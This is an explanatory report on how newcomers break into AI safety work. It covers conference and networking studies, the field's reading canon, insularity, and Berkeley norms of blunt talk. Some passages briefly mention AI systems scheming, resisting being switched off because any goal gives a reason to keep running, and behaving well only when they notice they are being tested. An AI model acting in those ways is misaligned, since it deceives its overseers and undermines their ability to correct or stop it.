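*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) tested much briefer meetings. A Harvard grant competition required applicants to attend one of three evening events. The experimenters randomly assigned 402 researchers to rooms of about 30 to 40 people, where they spent 90 minutes discussing posters of each other's ideas. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with the contact details and posters of all participants, including those in other rooms.

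Being in the same room raised the chance that two researchers applied for a grant together from 0.16% to 0.28%, an increase of 75%, though the true effect could be anything from close to zero to more than a doubling. Each person shared a room with about 32 others, so the central estimate implies that roughly one participant in 25 gained a grant partner, which is a good result for 90 minutes. Everyone had the booklet, so the result also suggests that meeting people helps in ways a directory alone does not.

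Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018) quotes a study of chemists by Catalini, Fons-Rosen and a colleague, which found that lower travel costs particularly helped good scientists in worse local environments. If this carries over to AI safety, a travel grant would help an engineer in Warsaw more than an equally able one in Berkeley.

It is less clear how far these results apply to hiring. Two researchers who like each other's ideas can start a paper at once, while an employer needs a vacancy, money for a salary and someone to supervise the new person. The participants were also established enough to be on a conference programme or to compete for a Harvard grant.

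The hurricane offers one direct hint about jobs, because it also stopped the first-round interviews that universities hold at the political science meeting. According to Campos and colleagues, the share of candidates who found academic posts that year was exactly the same as in the years before and after. Individual candidates may still have lost out to others or ended up in jobs that suited them less. But the number of vacancies probably affects how many people find jobs more than meeting employers in person does, and the complaint about too few jobs at the San Francisco fair is consistent with this.

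Attending a conference probably improves a newcomer's chances of being hired modestly, and much of that gain may come at the expense of candidates who weren't there. The field gains less than the newcomer does, unless employers find better people than they would otherwise have hired.

### Do conferences help outsiders?

The hurricane study gives some support to the view that conferences help outsiders more than insiders, because the collaborations that disappeared were mainly between people at different institutions. Insiders can get introductions from friends year-round, so a weekend when people are available to meet should matter more to someone with no friends in the field. EA Global also accepts most applicants.

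The opposing view is that admission favours people who already know effective altruism, before anyone books a meeting. One critic thought the EA Global team was in effect checking whether an applicant's view of the movement was close to the leadership's. The organisers replied that they want people to understand the movement, but try not to reward applicants for guessing the expected answer. They say some people who know little about it get in because they reason well about their plans.

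The 84% acceptance rate can't settle this because it covers only people who applied. It leaves out security engineers who have never heard of EA Global, as well as those who have but assume it isn't for them. That assumption is reasonable for someone who worries about AI but has no interest in effective altruism. EA Global is a good way to meet AI safety employers, but applicants have to show an understanding of effective altruism, which is odd because some of those employers now keep their distance from the movement.

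The organisers' best argument for an admissions bar is that it also helps newcomers. The organisers expect that without one, many more unsuitable people would apply, chance conversations would get worse and senior professionals would stop attending. Newcomers gain little from a conference that employers avoid. This argument justifies having some filter, but the filter needn't be knowledge of effective altruism. The San Francisco fair selected for work experience and still attracted 16 organisations, though no leading AI company was among them.

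Conferences seem to help most when someone has taken a course and formed a plan but hasn't met anyone in the community. They do much less for people who have the right skills but have never come across the community. The engineer in Warsaw is in the first group, so the EA Global application form would be worth an hour's work.

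## What are newcomers expected to have read, and does it narrow the field?

EA Global's admissions team looks for an understanding of effective altruism's ideas, and many AI safety employers look for something similar. The engineer in Warsaw could learn much of this cheaply at home from a few books and websites. But employers seldom tell applicants what to read, and she may not find out what she has missed until someone in the field explains it.

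### The shared reading

The oldest texts are Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Sequences", essays he published mostly between 2006 and 2009. They are about how to reason well, for instance by treating beliefs as probabilities and noticing one's own biases. They also contain early arguments that a very intelligent machine would not automatically share human values. The full set runs to more than 2,000 pages, so many newcomers read only a selection.

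Yudkowsky then wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction in which Harry investigates magic by experiment. Little of it is about AI, but according to Transformer, many of the field's most prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writing, including this story, helped bring them into it.

The researcher Shazeda Ahmed, a critic of the AI safety field, names three books as its canon in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, contains the classic argument for worrying about AI. Its best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up everything people need to live in order to make more of them. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) compares AI with other threats to humanity, such as engineered pandemics. In *What We Owe the Future*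 (2022), William MacAskill argues that protecting people who will live long after us is a moral priority.

All of this came out before ChatGPT, so someone could know it thoroughly and still have little idea how current AI systems work or what experiments researchers run on them.

Two texts from 2025 are more current and have reached more people. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build systems far more capable than people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. One experienced professional in her fifties had never considered working in AI safety until she read *AI 2027*. She then took courses and started looking for a job in the field, expecting the search to take 6 to 12 months.

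*AI 2027* also has critics within effective altruism. One complained that it forecasts when such systems will arrive by putting made-up numbers into a simple model, which gives a false impression of rigour. According to this critic, the authors responded that a bad model is better than none. A newcomer who reads only the scenario may not realise how much of the timing is guesswork.

Introductory courses mostly don't require the older books. BlueDot's courses have relied mainly on articles, papers and blog posts. The Center for AI Safety has a textbook, *AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024), which covers machine learning, safety engineering and governance. Courses like these teach the main ideas well enough, but a graduate may still not know which organisations disagree, or why.

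### The context argument

The 2025 essay in which a field-builder guessed how many jobs bypass open hiring also describes a pattern among professionals at EAGx conferences. These people took an introductory course, decided to change careers and applied for very selective jobs. Employers rejected them early and without feedback, even for positions more junior than the ones they already held. Some began to doubt that they could contribute at all.

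The field-builder thinks many of them had the skills but lacked context, meaning familiarity with the field's concepts, people, history and disputes. The essay's reading list includes the three books in Ahmed's canon, highlights from the Sequences, *The Alignment Problem*, *The Scout Mindset*, *Superforecasting*, *Avoiding the Worst* and *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*. The field-builder thinks applicants should also know how people such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton influenced the movement, and what motivates opponents such as Yann LeCun and Marc Andreessen.

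Applicants are expected to know some recent history, such as the collapse of FTX and why AI safety organisations keep their distance from effective altruism. They are also expected to know concepts such as recursive self-improvement (AI systems making better AI systems) and moral patienthood (whether a being's interests matter morally), though they needn't agree with any of it.

The field-builder thinks context matters most for field-building, big-picture strategy, theoretical research, management and raising money from the field's own donors. It matters less, in this view, for experimental research, communications, operations and specialities such as information security. This is plausible, since a strategist who doesn't know the old arguments may spend months rediscovering them, while a security engineer's work doesn't depend on what she thinks of Bostrom.

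Operations' place on this list is a little surprising, because personal connections seem to matter a lot for generalists. If both claims are right, an operations manager mainly needs someone to vouch for her, and she won't get that by reading nine books.

The field-builder also expects employers filling senior jobs to prefer someone with less experience and more context. An experienced newcomer might argue about which risks matter most, and managers assume that older people change their minds less easily. One commenter called this kind of assumption ageist. Another, who had just turned 50, had not encountered such prejudice and found people receptive.

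Some senior jobs require more than having read the right books. An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, gave the example of someone from quantitative finance who wants to become a grantmaker. Their skills would be useful, but they might also need to know the strengths and weaknesses of different plans for reducing risk, and who else funds them. Learning that can take much longer than reading the books.

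The evidence for the context argument is thin. The field-builder mostly heard from applicants, who had not been told why they were rejected, and many openings attract so many people that employers must reject even most of the good ones. The professional who thought they understood their rejection after attending an EA Global may have been right, but nobody checked with the employer.

At MATS, applicants' views on AI risk predicted their success much better than the range of their past AI safety activities did, which gives the argument some support. Knowing the field's ideas, or agreeing with them, may therefore matter more than having taken part in many of its activities.

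### Job knowledge or a badge?

The hiring manager who deliberately recruited outsiders disagreed with part of this. When the field-builder asked whether candidates must at least know terms like "moral patienthood", the manager replied that anyone interested in the job would probably understand the idea, even if they didn't know the term. The manager added that people enjoy using in-group language, even when an ordinary word exists, because it shows that they belong, and that it shuts others out. The field-builder accepted the distinction between understanding an idea and knowing the term for it, so the two disagree less than it first seemed.

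A useful test of whether newcomers need to know something is whether they would do the job worse without it. Suppose a grantmaker receives a proposal to study whether an AI system resists being switched off. She can judge it better if she knows the argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. It doesn't matter whether she learned this from Bostrom, a course or a friend. Knowing the plot of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* would help her chat with colleagues, but not judge the proposal.

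Employers could give all candidates the same short article and ask them to find the weakest step in its argument. Candidates wouldn't need to recognise any names, and a clever newcomer could do well, though people who had already read the article would still have some advantage.

Sometimes the reading clearly serves as proof of membership. *Against EA community received wisdom*, by a doctoral student at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputes some of the community's common opinions. Before making these criticisms, the student told readers that most of their recent friends were effective altruists, that they put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, and that they had read the Sequences and mostly liked them. The student included the last point to show that they were not "inferentially distant", meaning too far from the community's starting assumptions to follow its reasoning.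 This is only one example, but even an insider thought it necessary to give these credentials, which don't affect whether the criticisms are right.

One commenter on the field-builder's essay said that fitting in also meant signalling views unrelated to AI, namely left-leaning politics, atheism and globalism. The commenter gave no figures, and such signals would be hard to separate from the ordinary opinions of educated young people in London and San Francisco.

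Newcomers who know which answers are expected are also tempted to agree before they understand. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that newcomers may be confused by the arguments and still go home believing the conclusions. It also raises the possibility that this hardly matters, because people might do useful work without their own view of why AI safety is important. That seems right for someone who runs payroll, but it is less convincing for a researcher, who has to decide which problems are worth a year of work.

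The engineer in Warsaw would probably apply for experimental work first. For that, a course and a month of reading recent papers should help her more than reading 2,000 pages of the Sequences.

### Writing as a way in

She could also post on LessWrong, which is open to anyone and which Transformer calls a de facto gathering place for alignment researchers. A good post can attract detailed comments much faster than a journal would. The field-builder counts reading, writing and commenting on such forums as part of an applicant's context. A post can therefore be both a publication and an introduction, which is valuable for someone with no contacts.

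The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, is harder to join. According to Transformer, its rules require authors to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of excellent alignment work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough, but an unknown programmer with a series of good posts might get in.

This is fairer than a degree requirement in some ways, because people can read the work and judge it. But existing members decide what counts as excellent, and they may take much longer to trust an author whose questions they find uninteresting or who writes like a sociologist. Writing a series of long posts also takes free time and counts for little in most university careers.

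Using LessWrong can harm an academic's reputation. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that unsupported claims on the site lead some established academics to dismiss its users as overconfident amateurs. In 2023 he also listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write conference papers, nobody wanted to write them, and they were too busy.

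The first of these reasons is a frank admission of insularity, but it is now out of date for many newcomers. One reader of Transformer's article replied that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference.

### Does a close network narrow the research?

Critics also argue that people who read the same books, know each other socially and depend on the same funders will study too few things. After FTX collapsed, a group of effective altruists based this argument on research on collective intelligence, which suggests that groups should be diverse, egalitarian and open to many sources. They described effective altruism as relatively homogeneous, hierarchical and insular, and pointed out that almost nobody around FTX's charitable fund had seen the danger to the fund. The last point is weak evidence, since professional investors missed the danger too.

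*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) is the best-known academic study of the question. Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community maintains itself by looking at four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping movements had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. The community's recruiting and research support each other. A student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company, and then read research from the forums in the evening.

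Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when FTX money was pouring into an already tight-knit group. Some of that money let computer science professors take a semester off teaching. The professors treated it as an ordinary grant and, in her view, didn't look into the ideas behind it. She also said that she and her colleagues saw forum users advise each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism.

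Ahmed and colleagues give a persuasive account of how the AI safety community works. But they chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in any depth, so their account can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Most young disciplines also have favourite books, prizes and career advice.

The study also came out of a rival network. It appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the journal First Monday. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that she belonged to a community one might call AI ethics, and that the contributors had peer-reviewed one another's papers. Safety researchers would surely attract criticism for doing the same, though none of this makes the findings wrong.

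### What co-authorship shows

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the split between AI safety and AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as discrimination. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

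Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, safety or ethics, compared with about half if pure safety and pure ethics authors had paired up at random. Chains of co-authors also linked the two camps less often than chance would predict. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

The split is real, but the study overstates it. Just over half of the 4,564 authors belonged to neither camp, because their papers contained keywords from both. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact is fragile because the best-connected 5% of authors carry 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two camps. But the figure is still 86.4% when the camp labels are shuffled, and a few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together, whatever the subject.

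The study also provides little evidence about social life in Berkeley. It leaves out preprints and forum posts, where hub researchers publish much of their work, and it includes many academics who have probably never been to a group house. In any field, people who use different methods tend to write separate papers. A better test of insularity would check whether AI safety researchers in the hubs choose a smaller range of problems or cite fewer outsiders than AI safety researchers elsewhere.

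*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers. Safety researchers concentrated on anticipating risks from AI's capabilities, while ethics researchers concentrated on injustice and harms that have already happened. But both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

*Whose Safety?* finds a starker contrast, with 11% of safety papers mentioning harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from how the study defined its categories. It put each paper in only one and defined ethics as research on the harms AI causes to people and groups, so a safety researcher's paper on discrimination would count as ethics. Its finding that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics is more informative, because the definition of safety doesn't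 require such metrics.

Researchers' own reports support this. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers worked with other disciplines significantly less often than researchers who study governance or AI's social effects. The survey recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the fields together, so it probably missed the people least interested in that. One interviewee thought the two sides largely shared a way of thinking, and that the difficulty was finding the right experts to talk to.

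### Crowding into the same ideas

Transformer's main example of narrowing is mechanistic interpretability, which many trainees took up at about the same time. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge misguided and blamed it on the preferences of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders. Academics who study language models complained that the newcomers ignored mainstream conferences and kept reinventing existing methods. In 2025, Google DeepMind in effect pulled back from some of its own work on the subject.

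Researchers everywhere follow money and fashion, and DeepMind's decision suggests that AI safety researchers can change their minds. It is also unclear how much the network contributed to the trend towards interpretability. In the comments on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a sceptic points out that AI companies have commercial reasons to understand their own models. If interpretability would have grown anyway, the safety community deserves less credit and less blame for it.

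Research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers didn't intend, is a more worrying case. In 2025, a group of critics compared it to ape-language research 50 years earlier, when researchers who hoped to find language read too much into their animals' behavior. The critics noted that most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. They took the risk seriously and wanted stricter experiments.

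Outside checks seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication or audit of its central claim. But the sample was very small, only one person coded it, and a new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations properly.

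People who criticise the community from inside can suffer for it. Two researchers who attacked the methods of existential-risk studies in about 2021 said they lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Some of the disagreement was about whether funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. They published anyway, but others may have decided to keep quiet.

### Speed and shared assumptions

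Defenders of the field reply that it can't wait for formal publication. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT.

Shared assumptions also save time. Two researchers can start designing a better test right away if they both accept that a model might behave well only because it has noticed it is being tested, but they may spend their first month arguing if one of them doubts this. The field-builder thinks hiring managers have this in mind when they ask how much they would have to argue with a candidate about strategy.

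Early safety researchers had few outsiders to work with, so their isolation was only partly by choice. Krueger says that most academics thought the field very fringe until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

One of Transformer's readers thought most of the criticism was a few years out of date, and pointed out that BlueDot pays for advertisements on LinkedIn to find people outside the community. The same reader was astounded by the variety of research agendas, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Another replied that the AI Security Institute had tried to attract academics with a £15 million grant programme, but could fund only half the projects it wanted to. But a reader who runs an AI safety programme agreed with the article,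 saying that the field behaves like a start-up and spends too little time checking its assumptions.

The shared reading has not made everyone agree, and people have taken opposite lessons from the same author. Émile Torres, a former member of the movement and now a fierce critic, told Hendrix that Yudkowsky helped inspire Sam Altman and others to work on very powerful AI, which Yudkowsky now thinks would kill everyone. The canon probably narrows the questions people ask more than the answers they give. Its readers argue a lot about how soon superintelligence will come and whether anyone can control it, and much less about present harms, such as an algorithm that wrongly rejects job applicants.

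Some of this is a reasonable division of labour, since AI ethics researchers already study such algorithms. The need for speed is also a good reason to publish a preprint instead of waiting for a journal, but not to show drafts only to friends. A team that thinks it has caught a model scheming could send the experiment to a sceptical psychologist the day it goes online, and might have a serious objection by the end of the week.

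## How do habits of directness and disagreement affect newcomers?

A sceptic's objection is useful only if the sceptic is willing to voice it. Rationalists have thought more than most people about how to disagree, and have written rules for asking, arguing and criticising. *AI Safety and Neighboring Communities* (Sam Bowman, 2022), a guide for people coming from mainstream AI research, lists blunt communication, asking instead of hinting, and everyday use of probabilities and bets among the rationalists' signature features. Plenty of people in AI safety aren't rationalists, and there is little evidence on how common these habits are in London. But the engineer in Warsaw would certainly meet them on LessWrong and probably at dinners in Berkeley.

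### Asking, telling and guessing

Andrea Donderi introduced the distinction between ask culture and guess culture in a 2007 website comment, which Mother Jones' *askers vs guessers* (2010) quotes. In ask culture, people may request anything as long as they accept that the answer may be no. In guess culture, people avoid asking unless they are fairly sure of a yes, which requires shared expectations.

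Suppose the engineer wants a senior researcher to read her draft. An asker would ask him to read it. A guesser would mention that she had just finished a draft and wait for him to offer. If he is an asker, he may congratulate her without realizing that she wants him to read it.

*Ask and Guess*, a 2010 LessWrong post, is by a self-described guesser who often missed out on things for fear of seeming greedy. The post recommends asking when rejection is too common to be shameful, when handling requests is someone's job, or when refusing takes almost no effort. By that standard, the engineer should email the researcher.

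*Tell Culture* proposed another habit for rationalists in 2014, saying what you want and why, then letting the other person decide. The engineer would say she wants comments because she can't tell whether her experiment is sound, but would rather ask someone else than take up his evening. The argument for telling is that other people can't know what you're thinking and may not think to ask. Telling works only if everyone is honest. If she says she doesn't mind a refusal and then sulks, he will stop believing her.

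Readers disagreed about how tell culture feels to the listener. In one of the post's examples, you tell someone that you are starting to find the conversation unpleasant and aren't sure why. One commenter said hearing this would be stressful, because they would go back over everything they had said. Another said it would be reassuring, and that a made-up excuse would worry them more. *Reveal Culture*, a later critique, argues that askers who try tell culture mostly end up with ask culture plus blunter statements of their own needs.

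ES and Vaidehi warned newcomers in 2022 that Berkeley's rationalists tended to ask or tell people things directly, and that this could seem rude to people who weren't used to it.

### Rules for arguing

Someone who declares Crocker's rules invites others to tell them things as efficiently as possible, without trying to spare their feelings. If the engineer declared them, a colleague could tell her that her second experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations and that she should drop it. The name comes from Lee Daniel Crocker, an early contributor to Wikipedia. The wiki entry *Crocker's Rules*, by A legion of trolls, bogus and others (the names are pseudonyms), gives two main reasons for the practice. Politeness takes time, and people often keep unpleasant disagreements to themselves, which leads groups to make bad decisions.

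People can adopt Crocker's rules only for themselves, so someone who declares them still owes tact to people who haven't opted in. *Crock, Crocker, Crockiest*, a plan for a meetup where people practise the rules, suggests bandanas in different colours to show what sort of feedback each person wants.

Rationalists also like to put numbers on their beliefs. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* says members would give something a chance of 1% or lower instead of calling it extremely unlikely. Stating probabilities can reveal disagreements that would otherwise go unnoticed. For example, two researchers may agree that a model "might" be concealing its abilities when one means 5% and the other 60%.

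A belief is a crux if giving it up would change your mind about something else. CFAR teaches a technique called double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a belief that is a crux for both. In its example, one person supports school uniforms because they think uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. The other thinks this is nonsense, but would support uniforms if it were true. They can then look for evidence about how pupils treat each other instead of repeating their conclusions. CFAR says both people must want to know the truth and feel emotionally and socially safe with each other. Two friends can often meet these conditions, but a candidate and an interviewer may not.

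Betting is meant to discourage people from claiming more confidence than they have. If a colleague insists that a new model will fail a safety test, you might offer to bet $50 that it will pass. Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market* quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok as saying, "I am for betting because I am against bullshit." Another economist, Bryan Caplan, wrote on Econlib (2016) that he used to think people who bet were fools, and now thinks people who don't are "knaves".

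A third economist, Tyler Cowen, objected that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replied on Econlib that it would mainly tax false ideas, and people who think out loud but won't back down when listeners offer good criticism. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that willingness to bet depends on attitudes to risk as well as confidence. It also depends on money. A $500 bet is small for someone at an AI company but more than a week's rent for a visitor living on savings, so her refusal is weak evidence of what she believes.

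### Frank talk about talent

The member of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team who advised newcomers to arrive with a project also warned them that in some places they would hear a lot of open discussion of people's talent and "fit", and that someone might try to talk them out of a project because they seemed like the wrong person for it, even if the project was a good idea.

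There is a reasonable case for telling newcomers frankly whether they seem suited to AI safety work. Many applicants are rejected without explanation, and an honest opinion could save someone from spending a year on the wrong work. But opinions formed over dinner are likely to be poor. Even MATS's full application is an imperfect guide to how fellows will do, so a ten-minute conversation is not a good enough reason for a newcomer to abandon a career.

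The same adviser loved the culture's energy, ambition and truth-telling, but thought it could be tricky to adjust to. People in Berkeley "both are and seem really smart", so newcomers can easily just believe what they say. The adviser suggested keeping track of which ideas you have only heard and which you have thought through, and asking people how likely they think a claim is and what would change their minds. It also helps to notice when an expert in one subject is giving an offhand opinion about another.

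The adviser said newcomers should keep up with friends and family outside effective altruism, and should not expect a ready-made social scene or a mentor. The adviser also warned that they might feel pressure to be around the most impressive people, and encouraged them to be gentle with themselves about it. The adviser wanted newcomers who could disagree with high-status people, and ended by urging everyone to blurt out the truth while being mostly nice.

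This insider's account is useful because it describes problems that a recruiter would leave out. However, most of its advice is for newcomers to be more resilient, and whether they can safely disagree with a senior person also depends on how that person reacts.

### What people in Berkeley kept to themselves

The visitor who recorded Valentine's chance party invitation in February 2023 mainly wanted to find out what people in Berkeley felt unable to say. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with about 30. Most were involved in AI alignment to some extent. The visitor then wrote 23 vignettes based on about ten people, with names mostly from Shakespeare.

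Participants checked the vignettes, though some gave detailed corrections and others barely commented. The visitor chose some stories because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising, and did not know how representative they were. The questions were also about trouble voicing opinions, social pressure and alienation, which invited complaints. So the vignettes are evidence that certain fears existed, but not of how common they were.

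Hamlet, a young AI safety researcher, avoided asking "dumb questions". He had come to Berkeley to find mentors and collaborators, and feared they would dismiss him if he seemed stupid. So he mostly kept quiet and occasionally made a sophisticated remark.

Adrian developed his ideas through free association, parables and stream-of-consciousness writing. He restructured the text and added citations and arguments before posting it on LessWrong, because he expected readers to dismiss the original. An orderly argument is easier to check, but he also added rationalisations, so readers may have spent time on reasons that had little to do with why he believed the conclusion. Looking for cruxes (the reasons a belief actually depends on) is supposed to prevent this. Adrian had also become more reserved at parties after getting odd looks for talking about consciousness and moral realism (the view that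 there are objective moral facts).

Several people held back criticism of AI organisations. Othello thought that a friend's work at an AI company could be anything from insignificant to catastrophic for civilisation, but found it unbearably awkward to say so. Taurus had doubts about a deal that gave Anthropic computing power from Google. He didn't mention them to friends at Anthropic, partly because they might question whose side he was on and partly because he might apply for a job there. Thurio, who used to work at an AI organisation, thought its management had been terrible. When people asked, he offered only mild criticism, because the field was small and he doubted he could find equally valuable work outside it.

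Other silences had less to do with a particular employer:

- Brabantio avoided AI policy, because any opinion seemed to declare loyalty to a whole cluster of views.
- Cleon suspected that the field overvalued research that outsiders could easily evaluate. He feared that people would think he had something to hide if he said so.
- Seyton didn't criticise other people's alignment research because he expected long, tedious fights.
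- Cato kept half-formed ideas to himself, since listeners tended to tear them down.
- William rejected the transhumanist future, in which technology radically changes human beings, that others in Berkeley seemed to want. He was afraid of starting a culture war.
- Aaron had come to think that effective altruism's recruitment efforts might do harm. He kept quiet because he had once steered local members towards approved conclusions himself, and didn't want to attack a former collaborator's work.

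At a party, Ulysses overheard two influential people discussing how to look more altruistic without doing more good. He said nothing because he felt it wasn't his place to interrupt.

Some newcomers were unhappy, but Romeo, a graduate who had come for an AI safety programme, felt in his first week that he had finally come home. The people around him took the possible end of the world seriously and, in the vignette's words, spoke his language.

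Months later, before publication, the visitor recorded whether participants still agreed with their vignettes. They stood by 11 and felt more strongly about three, including Othello's and William's. They agreed less with six, including Hamlet's, Seyton's and Thurio's, and no longer agreed with Aaron's, Brabantio's or Cleon's. Ulysses no longer thought the conversation he overheard was typical. Taurus worried less about speaking frankly to friends, but not to more distant acquaintances.

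### Disagreeing with people who might hire you

A commenter on *Ask and Guess* explained how power can undermine a norm of openness without anyone breaking it. In the commenter's example, a boss asks everyone to work unpaid overtime in an office where people are free to refuse. At first only those who love the job agree, and they look good. Others notice and start agreeing too, until the few who still refuse look like bad colleagues. The boss eventually sees the resentment and asks only when it is essential, so the office ends up with a guess culture.

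Newcomers may hold back even when they are invited to criticize. Suppose a research lead, who may sincerely believe that he runs an open group, tells six trainees to challenge his ideas. One makes a clever objection and he praises her. Another asks what a basic term means, and he quietly decides that she is slow. The trainees can't see what he concludes, but they all need his endorsement, so the cautious ones stop asking questions.

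The Berkeley vignettes fit this explanation, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear. The visitor classified six of them as self-censorship in professional settings, and participants later withdrew two of these and weakened three. They may have overestimated the danger at first, or they may have become established enough that they no longer needed to worry, in which case the next newcomer would face the same problem. Fear for one's career also wasn't the only reason for silence, since Othello was worried about a friendship and Seyton was mostly tired of arguing.

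One reader thought Hamlet's strategy was bad and said every organisation they had worked for told newcomers to do the opposite. They argued that people soon forget silly questions, whereas failing to ask can lead to bad decisions. Another reader disagreed. He had asked a lot of questions in meetings at an employer outside effective altruism, and his boss later overheard a colleague saying not to invite him because he would slow everyone down. A third reader suggested starting with someone you trust, such as a supervisor, and building confidence from there.

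Another reader, who recognised many of the stories, pointed out that junior researchers hear that the field urgently needs people and then get rejected by it. Someone who has just been rejected several times will naturally be more afraid of looking stupid.

The first reader is probably right about most questions and most listeners. But only a few people could mentor Hamlet, and he can't easily recover from making a bad impression on one of them. A sensible compromise would be to take basic questions to peers or a trusted senior person and ask potential mentors about their own work.

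Mentors can do more than newcomers to fix this. They could ask basic questions in front of trainees and say what they will and won't count in an evaluation. Programmes could also collect criticism anonymously. Seyton complained that criticism of alignment research often wasn't anonymous, and that a pseudonym takes a while to earn credibility.

### Who would find these norms easy?

Research on culture suggests that newcomers' previous workplaces affect how they respond to directness and disagreement. *Professional and Institutional Contexts*, a VCU textbook chapter, contrasts countries where employees expect a clear hierarchy and instructions from above with countries like the US, where managers more often ask staff for their opinions. Someone from a hierarchical workplace might think a senior researcher who says "tell me why I'm wrong" is testing their loyalty or merely being polite.

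Locals can also miss newcomers' hints. *Conversing Across Cultures* (2003), by Sanchez-Burks, Lee and colleagues, reports four experiments on how Americans and East Asians use indirect language. Americans paid less attention to indirect cues at work than outside it, while East Asians paid about as much in both settings, so the gap between the two groups was larger at work. According to The University Record's *American workways can sabotage communication*, Sanchez-Burks thinks the US may differ from Mexico, Japan and India in a similar way.

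If this holds in AI safety, a researcher from Seoul might get on well with her American colleagues at a party, but she and they might misunderstand each other in a meeting on Monday. When she calls a plan "interesting" and looks away, they may miss the criticism. Berkeley could be especially confusing because people discuss work at parties, so it isn't obvious whether social or professional manners apply.

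The first of the four experiments is a good argument for plain speaking. American, Chinese and South Korean business students read a tactful summary of someone's poor evaluation, which ended with "Good job!", and tried to work out the original scores. The scores averaged about 3 out of 9, but every group guessed around 6, above the midpoint of the scale. Americans were further off when they thought the evaluation came from work (6.2) than from a friend (5.9), but there was no reliable difference between nationalities. The experiment can't show which nationality reads hints best, because an American wrote the summary and the researchers chose it for being unusually indirect. The evidence for a larger gap between nationalities at work comes from the later experiments, in which people described their own habits.

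National averages are a poor guide to individuals. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation was between people in the same country. Suppose one country's average on some value is one standard deviation above the typical country's, and another's is one standard deviation below. If values follow a bell curve, a random person from the first country will still score lower than one from the second about a quarter of the time.

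Taras and colleagues suggest that profession and social class may define cultures better than nationality does. In the World Economic Forum's *Do you culturally stereotype your colleagues?* (2016), Taras said he could predict people's values fairly accurately from their income, but would probably get them wrong from their nationality. The studies measured values, though, and people with the same values may still have different manners. One commenter on *Ask and Guess* grew up in a strong guess culture, went to a technical university full of askers, and took some years to get used to it. The engineer in Warsaw may also have got used to directness, from colleagues who criticise her code every day, and may find Berkeley easier than an American who has spent ten years in diplomacy would.

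Some newcomers will have the opposite problem. Dutch, German and Israeli workplaces have a reputation for blunter criticism than Californian or British ones. A Dutch researcher might take a Londoner's lukewarm "quite good" as praise, or offend a Californian by criticising their work without any compliments.

### Are rules easier to learn than hints?

Explicit norms may help outsiders even if they seem rude at first. The same commenter, who came from a Hispanic immigrant family, once dated someone from an upper-class New England background. Both had grown up with guess culture, and the commenter could tell that the partner's family was hinting but couldn't read the cues. A guesser who moves abroad may have to learn a new set of hints, whereas anyone can learn from a web page that it is fine to ask. Another LessWrong reader argued that hinting works badly among people from many backgrounds,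 because nearly everyone is an outsider.

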